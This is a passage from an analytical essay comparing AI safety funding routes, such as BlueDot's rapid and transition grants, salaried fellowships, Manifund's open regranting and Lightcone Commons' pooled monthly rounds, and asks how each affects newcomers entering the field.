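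Like the $40,000 guarantee in the earlier example, this would limit how badly a year could go. It would pay only people who have already won a grant, so it wouldn't help someone who can't get a first one. It could still affect who enters if newcomers heard about it before deciding whether to leave their jobs.

### Fast small grants

BlueDot has made far more grants to individuals than any other AI safety funder in 2026. By 1 November it had made 1,276, almost all of them that year, worth $9.15 million in total. They fall into two very different groups, both of which include biosecurity grants.

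| BlueDot programme | Grants | Total | Average | Time to apply | Average decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | 1,181 | $3.5M | About $3,000 | 15 minutes | 5 days |
| Career Transition Grants | 95 | $5.7M | About $59,000 | 45 minutes | 12 days |

For someone who needs $80,000 a year, an average rapid grant covers two weeks of income and an average transition grant covers about nine months. Rapid grants can pay for a course project, an event or a trip to meet researchers, so they help people find out whether they like the field. Only transition grants help with the harder problem of leaving a job, and they make up 7% of the grants and 62% of the money.

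Both programmes spare applicants a long wait during which their savings could run out. But the figures Manifund collected cover BlueDot's grants, not its applicants. They can't show whether the recipients would have entered the field anyway or what they did next.

Quick decisions are easiest to defend for small grants. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, five hours of checking would add 17% to the cost of a $3,000 grant but less than 1% to that of a $60,000 one. But a hurried reviewer may rely on signs that are easy to recognise, such as a familiar course or a known referee, which favours people already close to the field.

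Slow decisions aren't necessarily careful, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) took five months over its main round in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications. That comes to about nine minutes each, or 36 minutes for each of the 50 on which they had to form an opinion. Mowshowitz spent more than the expected 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time.

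Fast entry grants may also just move the shortage to the next stage. EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of courses, fellowships and retraining grants, but too few organisations to hire the people who come out of them. BlueDot's figures are consistent with this. It launched its transition grants in May 2026 and made 95 in about six months, or about 190 a year, while the MATS co-director's estimate of the field's growth implies roughly 150 new technical posts a year. Some of BlueDot's recipients will work on policy or biosecurity, and others may found something themselves, but many other programmes also train people for the technical posts.

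EA Funds argues for funding new organisations early. Founders usually have to turn down a safe job and spend months on uncertain fundraising, so more people might try if early funding were dependable. Whether a pilot project happens often depends on getting a first $25,000. EA Funds was raising money for such grants when it made this argument. Still, a new organisation that survives can employ several newcomers, while another retraining grant adds one more applicant for existing jobs.

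### Salaried posts

A job removes more of the barriers than any grant to an individual. It can come with health insurance and a visa, and the employer can draw on several donors. But a job also costs more. Using the estimates given earlier, a researcher on $80,000 costs an employer about $104,000 with taxes and benefits, and about $160,000 once an office and computing are included. A donor with $1 million could pay for 12 grants of $80,000 or about six jobs at $160,000. The real difference is smaller, because grantees have to pay for some of the same things themselves.

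There is little direct evidence on whether salaried jobs bring in different people. In Michigan, a guarantee of free tuition drew in far more poor students than information about aid did, and a salary is a similar guarantee. But the Michigan guarantee covered everyone the university admitted, while alignment employers have few places and tend to hire people who can already work almost independently.

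Salaried posts can shut out people with unusual ideas, since the employer chooses or at least approves the topic. Some posts allow more freedom. Schmidt Sciences, for example, is advertising for up to three fellows for 2027 at $160,000 each, with alignment and interpretability among its priorities. Three places won't change who enters the field, but a larger programme of this kind could give theorists a salary without making them join someone else's project.

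A training programme that promised every fellow an extension would be a middle option. Fellows would face one selection instead of two, and could tell a landlord or a partner how long their funding would last.

### Open review

Anyone can post or read a proposal on Manifund, and regrantors with their own budgets can fund it without asking a committee. Applicants don't need to know which donors exist. Between 1 January and 1 November 2026, Manifund moved about $7 million to about 167 projects.

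In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson, who works for Manifund, cites a success from late 2023. Four regrantors gave a total of $143,200 to the founders of Timaeus, a group that studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. It was the group's first funding, and Richardson thinks it sped up the research by months. The speedup doesn't show that open review found someone other funders would have missed, because one of the four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had already mentored one of the founders.

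The grantmaking.ai round also opened up the judging. Most of each application was public, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. The organisers aimed to decide within about two weeks of the July deadline for priority review. Reviewers could see one another's scores, which saves work but makes them more likely to follow one another. If three reviewers are each right about a project 70% of the time and judge independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If the second and third copy the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time, though the applicant appears to have three supporters.

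One reader suggested collecting reviewers' views privately before discussion, then seeing how they changed afterwards. The organisers had considered hiding the scores but decided against it for that round. Collecting views privately first would take almost no extra effort, and it would protect unknown applicants most, since reviewers are more likely to adopt other reviewers' opinions of someone they have never heard of.

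Public applications carry a different risk for people who still have a job. An engineer who publicly asks for money to leave may have to explain the request to a manager, and if it fails, future employers can find it. The round let applicants keep some sensitive details private, but the people with the most to lose may still not apply. However, applicants whom reviewers endorsed but didn't fund can later show the public endorsement to other donors.

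The organisers had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In their August retrospective, they wrote that they had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to settle their plans. By November they hadn't announced a second round, so a newcomer who found this route in July could not count on it in the autumn.

### Pooled rounds with many evaluators

Lightcone Commons says that the average wait for a charitable grant is six months or more, and that applicants often have to approach dozens of funders. Its platform lets them write one application for many donors. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lists only four required sections, covering the project, the use of the money, the people and the practical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting them. Evaluators can recommend projects that never applied, and the platform also brings in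 applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai.

Evaluators don't have to read everything. Mowshowitz, who is one of them, plans to ignore most projects outside a few familiar areas and leave those to other evaluators. Applications should therefore get better-informed readers than they did under SFF's process. But a proposal outside every evaluator's interests may get no reader, and this is most likely to happen to someone with a new idea and no contacts.

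Donors pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, of which 3% goes to the platform and 2% to the evaluators. On the $45 million expected in the first round, the fee would come to up to $2.25 million. An evaluator whom donors trust with $1 million earns $20,000 whether the money goes to two organisations or fifty individuals. If each grant takes two hours to assess, two grants take 4 hours and fifty take 100. The fee therefore gives evaluators no reason to do the extra work, though those who care about newcomers may do it anyway.

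Lightcone Commons closed applications for its first round in late August, and by mid-November it had decided its grants and published a report on them. One went to the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, which announced that it had received $275,000. Judging whether the platform widens the field would require knowing how many recipients had never had an AI safety grant before, and how the odds of funding for applicants without a previous grant compared with those for past grantees.

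The second round is due to close in mid-December, and the organisers now aim to hold one every month. Oliver Habryka, who launched the platform, hoped that monthly rounds would cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. Faster decisions could matter more to newcomers than the size of the pool. SFF has one main round a year and a five-month wait after the deadline, so someone who starts to need money on a random date waits eleven months on average, unless they get one of its faster early grants. Few people without savings can wait that long. Monthly rounds would leave evaluators less time to compare proposals, but someone who narrowly missed one round could try again a few weeks later.

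The platform accepts applications from anywhere, but Habryka warns that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. A shorter form and a faster decision can't remove that barrier for engineers there.
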